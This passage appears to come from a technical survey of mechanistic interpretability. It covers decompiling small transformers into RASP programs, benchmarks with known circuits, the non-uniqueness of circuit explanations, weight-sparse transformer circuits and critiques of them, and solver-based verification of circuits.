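One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original on every test except the deeper strings, where it did slightly better. At those depths, the real head often gives its highest score to the right bracket but spreads too much attention over others. Removing that spread also removes some of the model's errors. Selection in a RASP program is also all-or-nothing, so it could make a network look more reliable on new inputs than it is.

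Friedman and colleagues then trained larger models, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. Simplifying one head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The largest effect came from a head that behaves like an induction head. When they reduced its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in the languages not used in training. These figures cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

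The gap was absent for Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In a task that translates instructions into commands, there was no gap for a new verb and a small one for longer sequences. The gap was larger for predictions that require finding one exact position, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name, than for predictions of spaces and keywords. Friedman and colleagues note that fitting the simplifications to a wider range of data might shrink the gaps.

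The question-answering tests partly protect the Python programs from this criticism, because the benchmark questions are very different from children's stories. But the tests measure average accuracy, while Friedman and colleagues check whether the simplified model and the original make the same prediction each time. A model whose attention patterns are replaced by programs could keep its accuracy while getting different questions right. A benchmark average can also easily hide errors in a program for the induction-like head, because choosing the wrong earlier position would harm predictions at only a few tokens.

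## Small transformers rewritten as programs

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) rewrites whole transformers as programs in which every remaining query, key and value has a name. Hayes and colleagues' Python programs supply only attention patterns, and the network still computes everything else. The transformers in the RASP paper are much smaller than those Hayes and colleagues used, with one to four layers, and each learned a single task such as sorting or copying.

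### From weights to an exact program

Huang and colleagues write their programs in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which a selector contains numerical scores instead of true and false entries. The scores go through a softmax, so a head can spread its attention as a real transformer head does.

Every program starts with two variables at each position, `token` and `pos`. Each is a list of zeros with a single 1, which marks the token or the position. If $E$ and $P$ contain the network's learned embeddings, the residual stream starts as $x_i = E\,\mathrm{token}_i + P\,\mathrm{pos}_i$. The score of a first-layer head then splits into four terms:

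$$\begin{aligned} x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j = {} & \mathrm{token}_i^{T}\,(E^{T} W_{QK} E)\,\mathrm{token}_j + \mathrm{token}_i^{T}\,(E^{T} W_{QK} P)\,\mathrm{pos}_j \\ & + \mathrm{pos}_i^{T}\,(P^{T} W_{QK} E)\,\mathrm{token}_j + \mathrm{pos}_i^{T}\,(P^{T} W_{QK} P)\,\mathrm{pos}_j \end{aligned}$$

Each term becomes one `select` line. The matrices in brackets are easier to read than the original weights because their rows and columns stand for tokens or positions. In the first matrix, for example, the entry in row "7" and column "3" is the amount the head adds to the attention score when the query is a 7 and the key is a 3.

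The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of tokens and an average of positions, and both become new variables that later layers can read. Huang and colleagues prove that repeating this for every layer gives a program with exactly the same outputs as the network. The proof only applies if layer normalisation, which divides each residual vector by its own spread, can be changed to divide by a constant, because otherwise the sums wouldn't split. Many trained networks no longer work well after this change.

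The exact program is usually far too long to read, because each head makes new copies of the variables before it and later heads compare every pair of them. A network with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a network with four such layers becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues shorten the program in three steps:

1. **Remove connections.** They give each connection a gate and train the gates to close as often as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. They start with connections between whole components and only later consider single pairs of query and key variables, which avoids writing out millions of lines.
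2. **Split the MLPs.** An MLP reads many variables at once. Where they can, they fit a separate small MLP to each variable and add the results.
3. **Substitute readable operations.** They try to replace each matrix or MLP with an entry from a short library, such as "the key equals the query", "the key is one place before the query" or "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers.

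Huang and colleagues measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network predict the same token at every position that counted in training. One differing token makes the whole sequence a mismatch, so errors can't cancel as they can in an average loss. They require a match accuracy of at least 90% and choose the shortest program that reaches it. They estimate match accuracy from random inputs, whereas a solver can sometimes prove that the program and the network agree on all inputs.

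Among the networks that passed, match accuracy averaged 93% after the first step and 95% at the end. But the library covered only 34% of the `select` lines, 30% of the lines that turn variables into logits and 19% of the MLP operations. The researchers interpreted the rest by hand, from the matrices and sample inputs and outputs.

Match accuracy also compares only outputs, and the shortened program contains constants and small MLPs trained to imitate the network. A high score shows that the remaining variables are enough to reproduce the network's predictions. An interchange intervention on one of those variables would test more directly whether the network uses it as the program does.

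### A program for copying

In one task, the network reads a list of numbers without repeats and has to copy it after a separator. The program extracted from a network with two layers of one head each has two attention steps:

| Query | Key | Match rule | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pos` | `pos` | The key is one place before the query | `token` | `a1`, the previous token |
| `token` | `a1` | The key equals the query | `token` | `a2`, the token to copy next |

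The next line raises the logit of whatever token `a2` contains. Another adds a constant that favours the end marker when there is nothing left to copy, and a softmax gives the prediction. For the list 7, 3, 9, the second attention step works like this:

| Current token | Where `a1` matches | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | At the first 7, through a special rule for the separator | 7 |
| 7 | At the 3, because a 7 came before it | 3 |
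| 3 | At the 9, because a 3 came before it | 9 |
| 9 | At the separator | End marker |

This is the two-head induction specification, but no researcher had to propose it. In the Redwood team's model, which was trained on ordinary text, the initial version of the same specification recovered only 35% of the loss. The comparison is loose because the scores measure different things, but training a network only to copy lists does not reward additional behaviors such as parroting.

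Other programs differ from what a programmer might write. The sorting program in *Tracr* counts how many tokens are no larger than each one, which gives that token's place in the sorted list, and then moves it there. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted does a slightly different task, writing the sorted list one number at a time, and it never computes a place. At each step, the current number is the query, and the head attends most to keys slightly larger than it. When the network has just written 9 and the list also contains 10 and 15, most of the attention goes to 10. An MLP then picks the largest entry of the resulting average. If no larger number exists, the attention is spread widely, and this pattern makes the MLP output the end marker.

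A program for nested brackets tracks depth even though attention produces proportions, not counts, a problem that also came up in the parenthesis checker. The network has to predict which symbols may come next when brackets can be at most four deep. The program's single attention step spreads its weight equally over everything so far, including the start marker. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share serves as the unit for measuring depth. Another opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share. After the marker and the string `(()`, the shares are 0.25 for the marker, 0.50 for `(` and 0.25 for `)`. The difference between the bracket shares is 0.25, or one unit, so the depth is 1.

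### Networks that generalise and networks that don't

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in networks that still worked on the longer inputs, because earlier research had linked this ability to whether a short RASP program exists for the task.

For each task, they kept the network that generalised best:

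| Tasks | Did the best network generalise? | Number of tasks | Successfully rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting, counting and copying | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic: copying with repeats, parity and binary addition | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The contrast also appears within a single training run. After 1,400 steps, a copying network was right on 99.9% of inputs up to length 50 and 99.2% of those up to length 100, but only 81.0% of longer ones. Huang and colleagues couldn't rewrite this version as a program. They could rewrite the finished network, which scored about 99% on the longest inputs.

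Part of the contrast may come from the test, because a program has to match the network on all lengths up to 150, including those where the network fails, and few short programs would reproduce a network's mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to length 50, they could rewrite three of the six. They still couldn't rewrite the other three, so mistakes on long inputs can't be the whole explanation for those.

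The link between generalising and being rewritable as a program is also less exact than the table suggests. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starting weights. Of the 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be rewritten, but they were not the same 56. In a task with three interleaved majority votes, two networks could be rewritten although none of the ten generalised. In a task that involved copying lists in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten generalised but only seven could be rewritten.

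Layer normalisation caused most of the failures to rewrite networks that did generalise. The bracket networks for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 yielded similar programs, but the one for depth 3 could not be rewritten because it didn't work with the constant. Depth 3 probably doesn't require a fundamentally different algorithm, so a failure to rewrite a network is weak evidence that it contains no simple program. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss such programs, though they consider this uncommon.

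Readability sometimes costs accuracy:

| Task | Layers and heads per layer | Match after pruning | Match with readable operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of zeros and ones | 1 and 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent letter | 4 and 4 | 98% | 100% |
| Sorting | 1 and 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 2 and 4 | 94% | 91% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 2 and 2 | 92% | 80% |
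| Three interleaved majority votes | 4 and 1 | 97% | 97% |

The program for the most frequent letter shrank from 16 million lines to three. The readable program for the smaller network in the interleaved task fell below the 90% standard, and so did one of two counting programs, which scored 86%.

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be rewritten as a program, because the training text is so varied, but they consider it possible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks.

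### Networks with a known answer

When a specification scores badly on an ordinary trained network, the specification may be wrong or the test may be faulty. Researchers can separate these possibilities by using a network whose algorithm they know in advance. They can run the test on the true specification and count how often the test rejects it, then run it on altered specifications and count how often it accepts them.

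*Tracr* compiles RASP programs into transformers without training. It gives each variable in a program its own dimensions of the residual stream, turns each `select` into a QK matrix and each `aggregate` into an OV matrix, and implements the remaining operations as MLPs. The program is therefore the network's true specification by construction. Shi and colleagues' statistical tests accepted the true circuits of two Tracr networks. The adding graph in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* provides a test case where the specification is known to be false.

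Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, with no layer normalisation and no overlap between variables. *Tracr* tries to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" kept its performance after compression from 14 dimensions to 6. The compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It seems to have replaced a separate dimension for each target position with a single number, so a test might be right to reject the original specification for the compressed network. *Tracr* therefore treats success on compiled networks as a minimum standard for a method, not as full validation.

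*InterpBench* (2024) trains networks to implement a known circuit instead of setting their weights by hand. During training, interchange interventions push parts of the network to behave like the variables assigned to them, and a penalty discourages the other parts from affecting the output. Training without this penalty failed to produce the intended circuits. The collection contains 86 small transformers.

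*InterpBench* allowed a direct comparison of methods that search for circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them, was substantially better at finding the true circuit than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the network. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a version of edge attribution patching. This ranking measures how well the methods find connections, not how often a test of named variables would accept a false specification. Each network also implements only one algorithm, so *InterpBench* is better at exposing methods that fail than at showing that a method will work on a language model.

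Another approach builds the specification into the architecture. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen train modified transformers in which each head reads exactly one named variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. The outputs of different heads stay separate instead of adding up in a shared stream, so researchers can convert the trained network directly into a program. They don't have to find out what each head reads, but only for networks built this way. Huang and colleagues work with ordinary transformers, so they have to discover which variables matter.

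### Many explanations that all pass

A test that accepts the true specification can also accept many others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to check nearly every candidate specification. The networks have no attention heads, but researchers apply the same kind of tests to transformers.

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and returns true if either holds. These algorithms give the same answers but have different intermediate variables.

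Méloux and colleagues looked for parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, then tried to label each remaining neuron with a logic gate. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

A single invented neuron shows how several labels can fit. Suppose its activation counts the true inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | Label if 1 and above means "true" | Label if only 2 means "true" |
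|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false | false |
| 0, 1 | 1 | true | false |
| 1, 0 | 1 | true | false |
| 1, 1 | 2 | true | true |
| Gate | | OR | AND |

Both labels agree with every activation, and the choice of threshold determines which gate the neuron is said to compute.

Méloux and colleagues started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. They tested the alignments between variables and neurons with interchange interventions, and accepted only those with 100% accuracy. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different alignments in total. This result is more troubling for substitution tests because the experimenters only chose groups of neurons and ranges of activation, whereas Sutter and colleagues needed very flexible maps to fit arbitrary algorithms to a network.

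Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and two circuits can share most of their neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases in which an intervention could expose a wrong variable. A false specification can fail on many more inputs when the transformer must copy lists of up to 150 tokens.

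When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

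### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Any explanation that helps predict or control a network may be enough for that purpose, but finding the algorithm the network runs requires stricter criteria. They would use this distinction to settle the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's groups over subspace patching, since the two groups wanted different things from an explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

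Huang and colleagues' results suggest that explanations vary less when they don't name particular heads. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of remaining connections, but all ten yielded the same program because a program doesn't record which head or layer performs a step. On copying without repeated pairs, though, the seven networks that Huang and colleagues could rewrite yielded four different programs. One combines three neighbouring tokens in an MLP, and another, from a checkpoint of the same network, does all its matching with attention.

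They also pruned each network repeatedly with different penalties for length. For 10 of the 21 networks, every run that passed gave the same program. For 17 of the 21, the connections in every run were a subset or superset of those in the reported program. These results are much more stable than Méloux and colleagues' results, but all the runs used one search method, while Méloux and colleagues deliberately looked for every explanation that would pass.

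### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites this non-uniqueness as a reason to ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They consider two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To test this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter to the task. They then measure how closely a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If networks 1 and 2 use the same algorithm, a variant of network 1 should be no closer to network 1 than network 2 is. Each round makes this comparison once from each side and scores 1 whenever the network's own variant is at least as close. With a total score of $s$ after $n$ rounds,

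$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the network's own variant is closer half the time, $s/n$ is 1 and congruity is 1. If it is always closer, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the measure on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six RASP solutions, four that sort the numbers first and two that look for duplicates by counting. For each solution, they produced 100 networks with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the algorithms.

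Congruity was high between networks that shared a solution and lower between networks that didn't. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting solutions, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. In this setting, the measure therefore distinguishes matching algorithms from different ones and also reflects how different they are. But it compares networks with each other, so it can't be used to check whether a written specification of either one is correct.

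Sun and Toneva also measured congruity on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit, while Pythia models of different sizes share another. Average congruity was 0.73 between the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 across the two families. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

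This evidence is weaker than the calibration. Models from one family also share much of their design and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. The method also relies on the published circuits, because it creates variants by changing components outside them. If a circuit leaves out something important, as the original indirect-object circuit seems to, a variant may no longer use the same algorithm as the network it came from.

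## The quote-closing circuit and checks by solver

A circuit is easier to specify when the network has few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. Each neuron has so few connections that the team could draw one circuit weight by weight, even though these networks, unlike the modified transformers of Friedman, Wettig and Chen, don't have a named variable for every input. The circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

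### Training with most weights at zero

The models have roughly the same design as GPT-2. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They start with a dense network and gradually reduce the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again later, because the optimiser keeps computing updates for it. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

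A dense network can spread a concept such as "inside a string" over many dimensions of the residual stream. In a sparse network this would use up scarce connections, so training favours putting the concept in one or a few channels, where a channel is a single coordinate of the residual stream or of a head's query, key or value. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way.

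Gao and colleagues isolate a circuit by pruning. Each node is a single neuron or channel, far smaller than an attention head, and each edge is one nonzero weight. They attach an on-off switch to every node and train the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. A node that is off takes its average value over the training text, at every position and on every prompt. They look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They also rescale and shift the final logits, because pruned models are often badly calibrated.

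Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text.

### One string through the circuit

In the quote task, the string opens with the token `("` or the token `('`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and its main parts are:

| Part | What it carries |
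|---|---|
| Channel 985, written by the first MLP | Positive on both opening quotes ("a quote is here") |
| Channel 460, written by the same MLP | Positive on `("`, negative on `('` |
| Query of head 82 in layer 10 | A positive constant |
| Key of head 82 | "A quote is here" |
| Value of head 82 | The type of quote |
| Output of head 82 | Higher logit for the matching closing quote |

Take the unfinished line `print('hello world`. With invented numbers, and a constant query of 4, the head computes the following at the last token:

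| Token | Key | Score | Attention | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 1.7% | 0 |
| `('` | 1 | 4 | 94.8% | −1 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 1.7% | 0 |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 1.7% | 0 |

The output is about −0.95, and a negative output favours `')`. If the string had opened with `("`, the keys and the attention would be the same, but the value would be +1 and the output would favour `")`. The specification therefore predicts that swapping the values between these two prompts will change the answer and that swapping the keys will not.

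Gao and colleagues tested the query entry by replacing the query with a constant on the whole training distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed the query. The constant scores about 82% on the recovered-loss scale.

They also found that, in ordinary training text, the channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was unusually clean. Their description of the circuit covers strings that are still open, but it doesn't explain how the channel returns to zero after a string closes, even though the head can still attend to the opening quote. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so the others may be responsible for this reset.

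### Sufficiency, necessity and two successful attacks

The circuit does the task almost perfectly when every other node is held at its average. In the reverse test, Gao and colleagues ablated the nodes in their circuits and left the rest of each network intact, which severely damaged performance. On these grounds, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the quote circuit as both sufficient and necessary.

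Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, they found that resampling the unimportant nodes was already much harder to pass than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations should hurt the model more often than they help.

A second circuit, which counts brackets, led to predictions about the unpruned model. The task is to close a Python list with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. One head attends about equally to every token and so computes the average of an "open bracket" signal. A later head uses this average as its query, and its softmax acts as a threshold. An average is an unreliable way to count, as an invented threshold of 0.15 shows:

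| Prompt | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |

Both errors occurred. Unmatched brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list as if it were nested, and long nested lists made it leave out a bracket. The second error varied with the strength of the channel that holds the average. It also appeared in dense models of similar ability, which may count brackets in the same way. The bracket networks that Huang and colleagues rewrote as programs avoid this problem by measuring depth in units of the start marker's share of attention.

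These predictions are good evidence for the averaging step because they concern new inputs and the complete model, but the quote circuit has no comparable test.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, and it resembles an induction circuit. One head copies the name `current` to the token `set()`, where the name serves as a key. When the name appears again, a later head matches it with that key and retrieves the type. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this account than of their account of the quote circuit.

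They also tried to carry results over to an ordinary dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and applied the translated change to the dense model, it became much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They describe both results as preliminary.

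### Can pruning create a circuit?

Pruning searches a very large number of subnetworks for one that does the task, and the one it finds may not be the one the full network uses. Suppose one node adds 2 to the logit of a word after male names, and another subtracts 2. The two cancel in the full network, but if pruning turns off the second node, the remaining subnetwork raises the word's logit by 2 after male names.

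Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested for this on models trained on simple English stories. He first reproduced the main result. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, although on one of three tasks this held for only two of the sparse models. The circuits also looked interpretable, but he then found four reasons to doubt them.

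The first came from a nonsense task. In the ordinary task, the model completes "when {name} {action}," with "he" or "she". Drori changed the targets to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, which a good model of English would not predict. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means a probability above 95% for the nonsense target. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find, but 30 nodes is still very few.

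A second problem is that pruning can change how a head attends. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit for the pronoun task contains this head's value channels but none of its query or key channels, so its attention is uniform. The circuit still works because the remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A specification based on the circuit would therefore misdescribe how the head finds the name in the full model.

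A node can also represent something different in a pruned circuit than in the full model. In one pruned circuit, a node's activation is negative on questions and close to zero elsewhere. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question.

The last test checked whether pruned circuits generalise as the full model does. In prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right pronoun refers to the first person, so the answer is "him". Drori pruned using only prompts with one male and one female name. Two rules work on these prompts:

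| Names | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia, Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo, Peter | him | her | him |
| Mia, Rita | her | him | her |

The full model was right on 89% of prompts with different genders and 81% of those with the same gender, so it can't be relying mainly on the second rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, as the second rule would.

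Layer normalisation may be part of the cause. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, and the final normalisation then scales it up more than usual, so a few nodes can have an exaggerated effect on the logits. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

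Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but doesn't treat his results as evidence against sparse training itself. His results also don't show that the quote circuit is wrong, since he studied other tasks and replaced inactive nodes with zero instead of their average. He chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have added around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The quote circuit at least includes the query and key that produce its attention pattern. But its sufficiency score is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from the same kind of search that succeeded on nonsense.

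A reader who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems in a comment on Drori's post. If an experimenter ablates many nodes at once, the search can select nodes whose effects cancel. The commenter recommended ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they decompose weights. A circuit that depends on cancellation should then fail.

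*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits, in models from Gao's and Drori's work. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are interpretable on their own, unlike those in dense models. This result supports sparse training but does not show whether a pruned circuit is faithful.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

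All these tests use a sample of inputs, so a specification can pass them and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses a solver to check every input in a limited domain. The solver receives a set of equations and inequalities, and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Let $C$ be the circuit's choice between two closing tokens, $P$ the choice made by a symbolic rule, and $D$ the domain. The solver's task is to find

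$$x \in D \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x) \neq P(x)$$

If the solver finds an input in $D$ on which the circuit and the rule disagree, that input is a counterexample to the rule. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuit and the rule agree on all of $D$.

Somani first did this with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model learned to close quotes and to choose between square and curly closing brackets. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The extracted circuits have three and six edges, and both matched their rules on every input.

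With so few inputs, running the circuit on each one would be enough to establish agreement. Exact methods are more useful for a property that covers infinitely many cases. Somani also proved that the circuit's choice stays the same when every coordinate of its final residual vector changes by up to 0.01. In a model without a final normalisation, the largest safe change has a simple formula. If the chosen token's logit leads by $m$, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the unembedding directions of the chosen and the other token, the limit is

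$$\rho = \frac{m}{\lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the coordinates. With a lead of 3 and a total difference of 150, the choice is safe against any change smaller than 0.02 per coordinate.

The solver also checked whether the answer stays the same when irrelevant parts of the input change, and whether every edge matters for at least one input. A circuit can pass the second check and still be larger than necessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the circuit combines them with XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is $x_2$. Removing any one component gives a wrong answer on some input, but removing both copies of $x_1$ together changes nothing, so the component that outputs $x_2$ is enough on its own.

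### Changes to the architecture

An ordinary transformer is hard to encode for a solver, so Somani replaced several of its parts:

| Standard part | Difficulty for the solver | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Exponentials | Sparsemax, which is linear in pieces and gives many positions exactly zero attention |
| GELU activation in the MLPs | A curved function | LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight lines |
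| Layer normalisation | Square roots and division | A piecewise-linear normalisation, later no normalisation at all |
| Query-key matching | Products of two unknown quantities | A fixed program that selects positions |

The substitute for layer normalisation made robustness hard to prove even in the tiny network. In a retrained version, half of the inputs for each task were close to a boundary between two linear pieces, and the verifier returned "unknown". Somani found no wrong decisions there, so the failure was in the proof method. Removing normalisation altogether solved the problem.

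In a model the size of GPT-2 small, these changes reduced general ability only slightly. Loss on web text rose from 3.134 in the baseline to 3.197 with sparsemax and LeakyReLU, and to 3.206 after further training to remove normalisation. The changes made a proof easier, but it still wasn't possible because the query-key products in a model of this width were too complex.

### A proof about a rebuilt circuit

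Somani first searched the larger model for circuits that were exactly right. In each round, he chose circuits using one set of prompts, tested them on new prompts, and then added those prompts to the search set. In the final round, a quote circuit with 17 edges was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. The bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only after it had grown to 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads. Both tasks require the network to find an opening symbol and copy its type, so the difference in circuit size probably comes from how this network distributes the computation.

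He then built a circuit that he could verify. The domain was a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half with single quotes and half with double quotes. He replaced the query-key matching in two heads with short programs that select positions by token and location. The heads kept their value and output matrices, which he could adjust.

Retraining the whole model with the programs in place gave correct answers, but removing both programs together changed none of the answers, because the network had learned to work without them. The same thing happened in the model with 8,000 parameters. Somani therefore froze everything except the two heads' value and output weights. Removing the heads also removes these trained weights, so training can't create a new way to answer without the programs.

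After another round of pruning, only one of the two program heads remained, in a circuit with three edges:

$$\text{embedding} \to \text{first MLP} \to \text{head 7.11} \to \text{logits}$$

This resembles Gao and colleagues' quote circuit, in which an early MLP also prepares information about the quote and a later head copies its type. The verifier proved all four properties on the 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. Because the program's selection is fixed for each prompt, the check needed exact arithmetic but no search.

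The proof doesn't extend to the full network, because the verifier set the contributions of all deleted edges to zero and the full network still has them. Even when the full network gives the same answer as the circuit, it may do so by another route. Somani measured such a route in the model before installing any programs. The model still chose the right quote on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts after both of the original heads were removed. Removing the whole circuit he had selected at that stage lowered this to 710, close to the 640 that a model would get by always giving the same answer. The redundant route remains in the rebuilt model, so the proof shows what the circuit does in isolation, but not how much the network relies on it.

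The result also concerns only the choice between two tokens, so a third token could still have a higher logit. Somani makes no claim about prompts outside the list, and he reports that the solver found a counterexample for one such input. The proof applies to a copy of the circuit that uses exact arithmetic, whereas the running model rounds its numbers. He has not yet built a verified bracket circuit at this scale.

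### Checking a surrogate

When a circuit is too complex to encode, Somani fits a small surrogate network to the circuit's inputs and outputs. A solver then compares the surrogate with a proposed program. He applies this method to circuits derived from Gao and colleagues' work on quotes and brackets.

Both programs matched every example used to select them. The solver proved that the bracket program matched its surrogate on every input in the domain, but it found that the quote program failed on the input `!`, `"`, `!`. The program output a double quote, while the circuit and its surrogate both output a single quote. The program's answer seems sensible, but a specification has to reproduce the circuit's mistakes too.

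This kind of proof is another step removed from the network, because it shows that the program matches the surrogate. It applies to the circuit only on inputs where someone has checked that the surrogate and the circuit agree. It also compares only answers, so the surrogate could reach them by steps that the circuit doesn't take.

### Guarantees over a range of patched values

Solvers can also address the choice of replacement value, which greatly changed the scores of the indirect-object circuit. Mean ablation tests one value for each component outside the circuit, and resampling tests a finite number. If a component matters only when its activation is above 0.9, both methods can miss its effect.

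Hadad and colleagues instead require a circuit to work for every value that the other components could take as the input varies over a continuous region. Let $f_G(x)$ be the full network's output on an input $x$, and $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ the circuit's output when the components outside it have the activations $\alpha$. The circuit is patching-robust if

$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f_G(x) \rVert \le \delta$$

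for each reference input $x$ and every $\alpha$ that some input in the region produces, where $\delta$ is the largest acceptable difference. To check this, they join two copies of the network. One copy runs in full on an input $z$ from the region and supplies the activations $\alpha$. The other runs the circuit on $x$ with those activations in place. A verifier then tries to prove that the circuit's output stays within the limit for every possible $z$.

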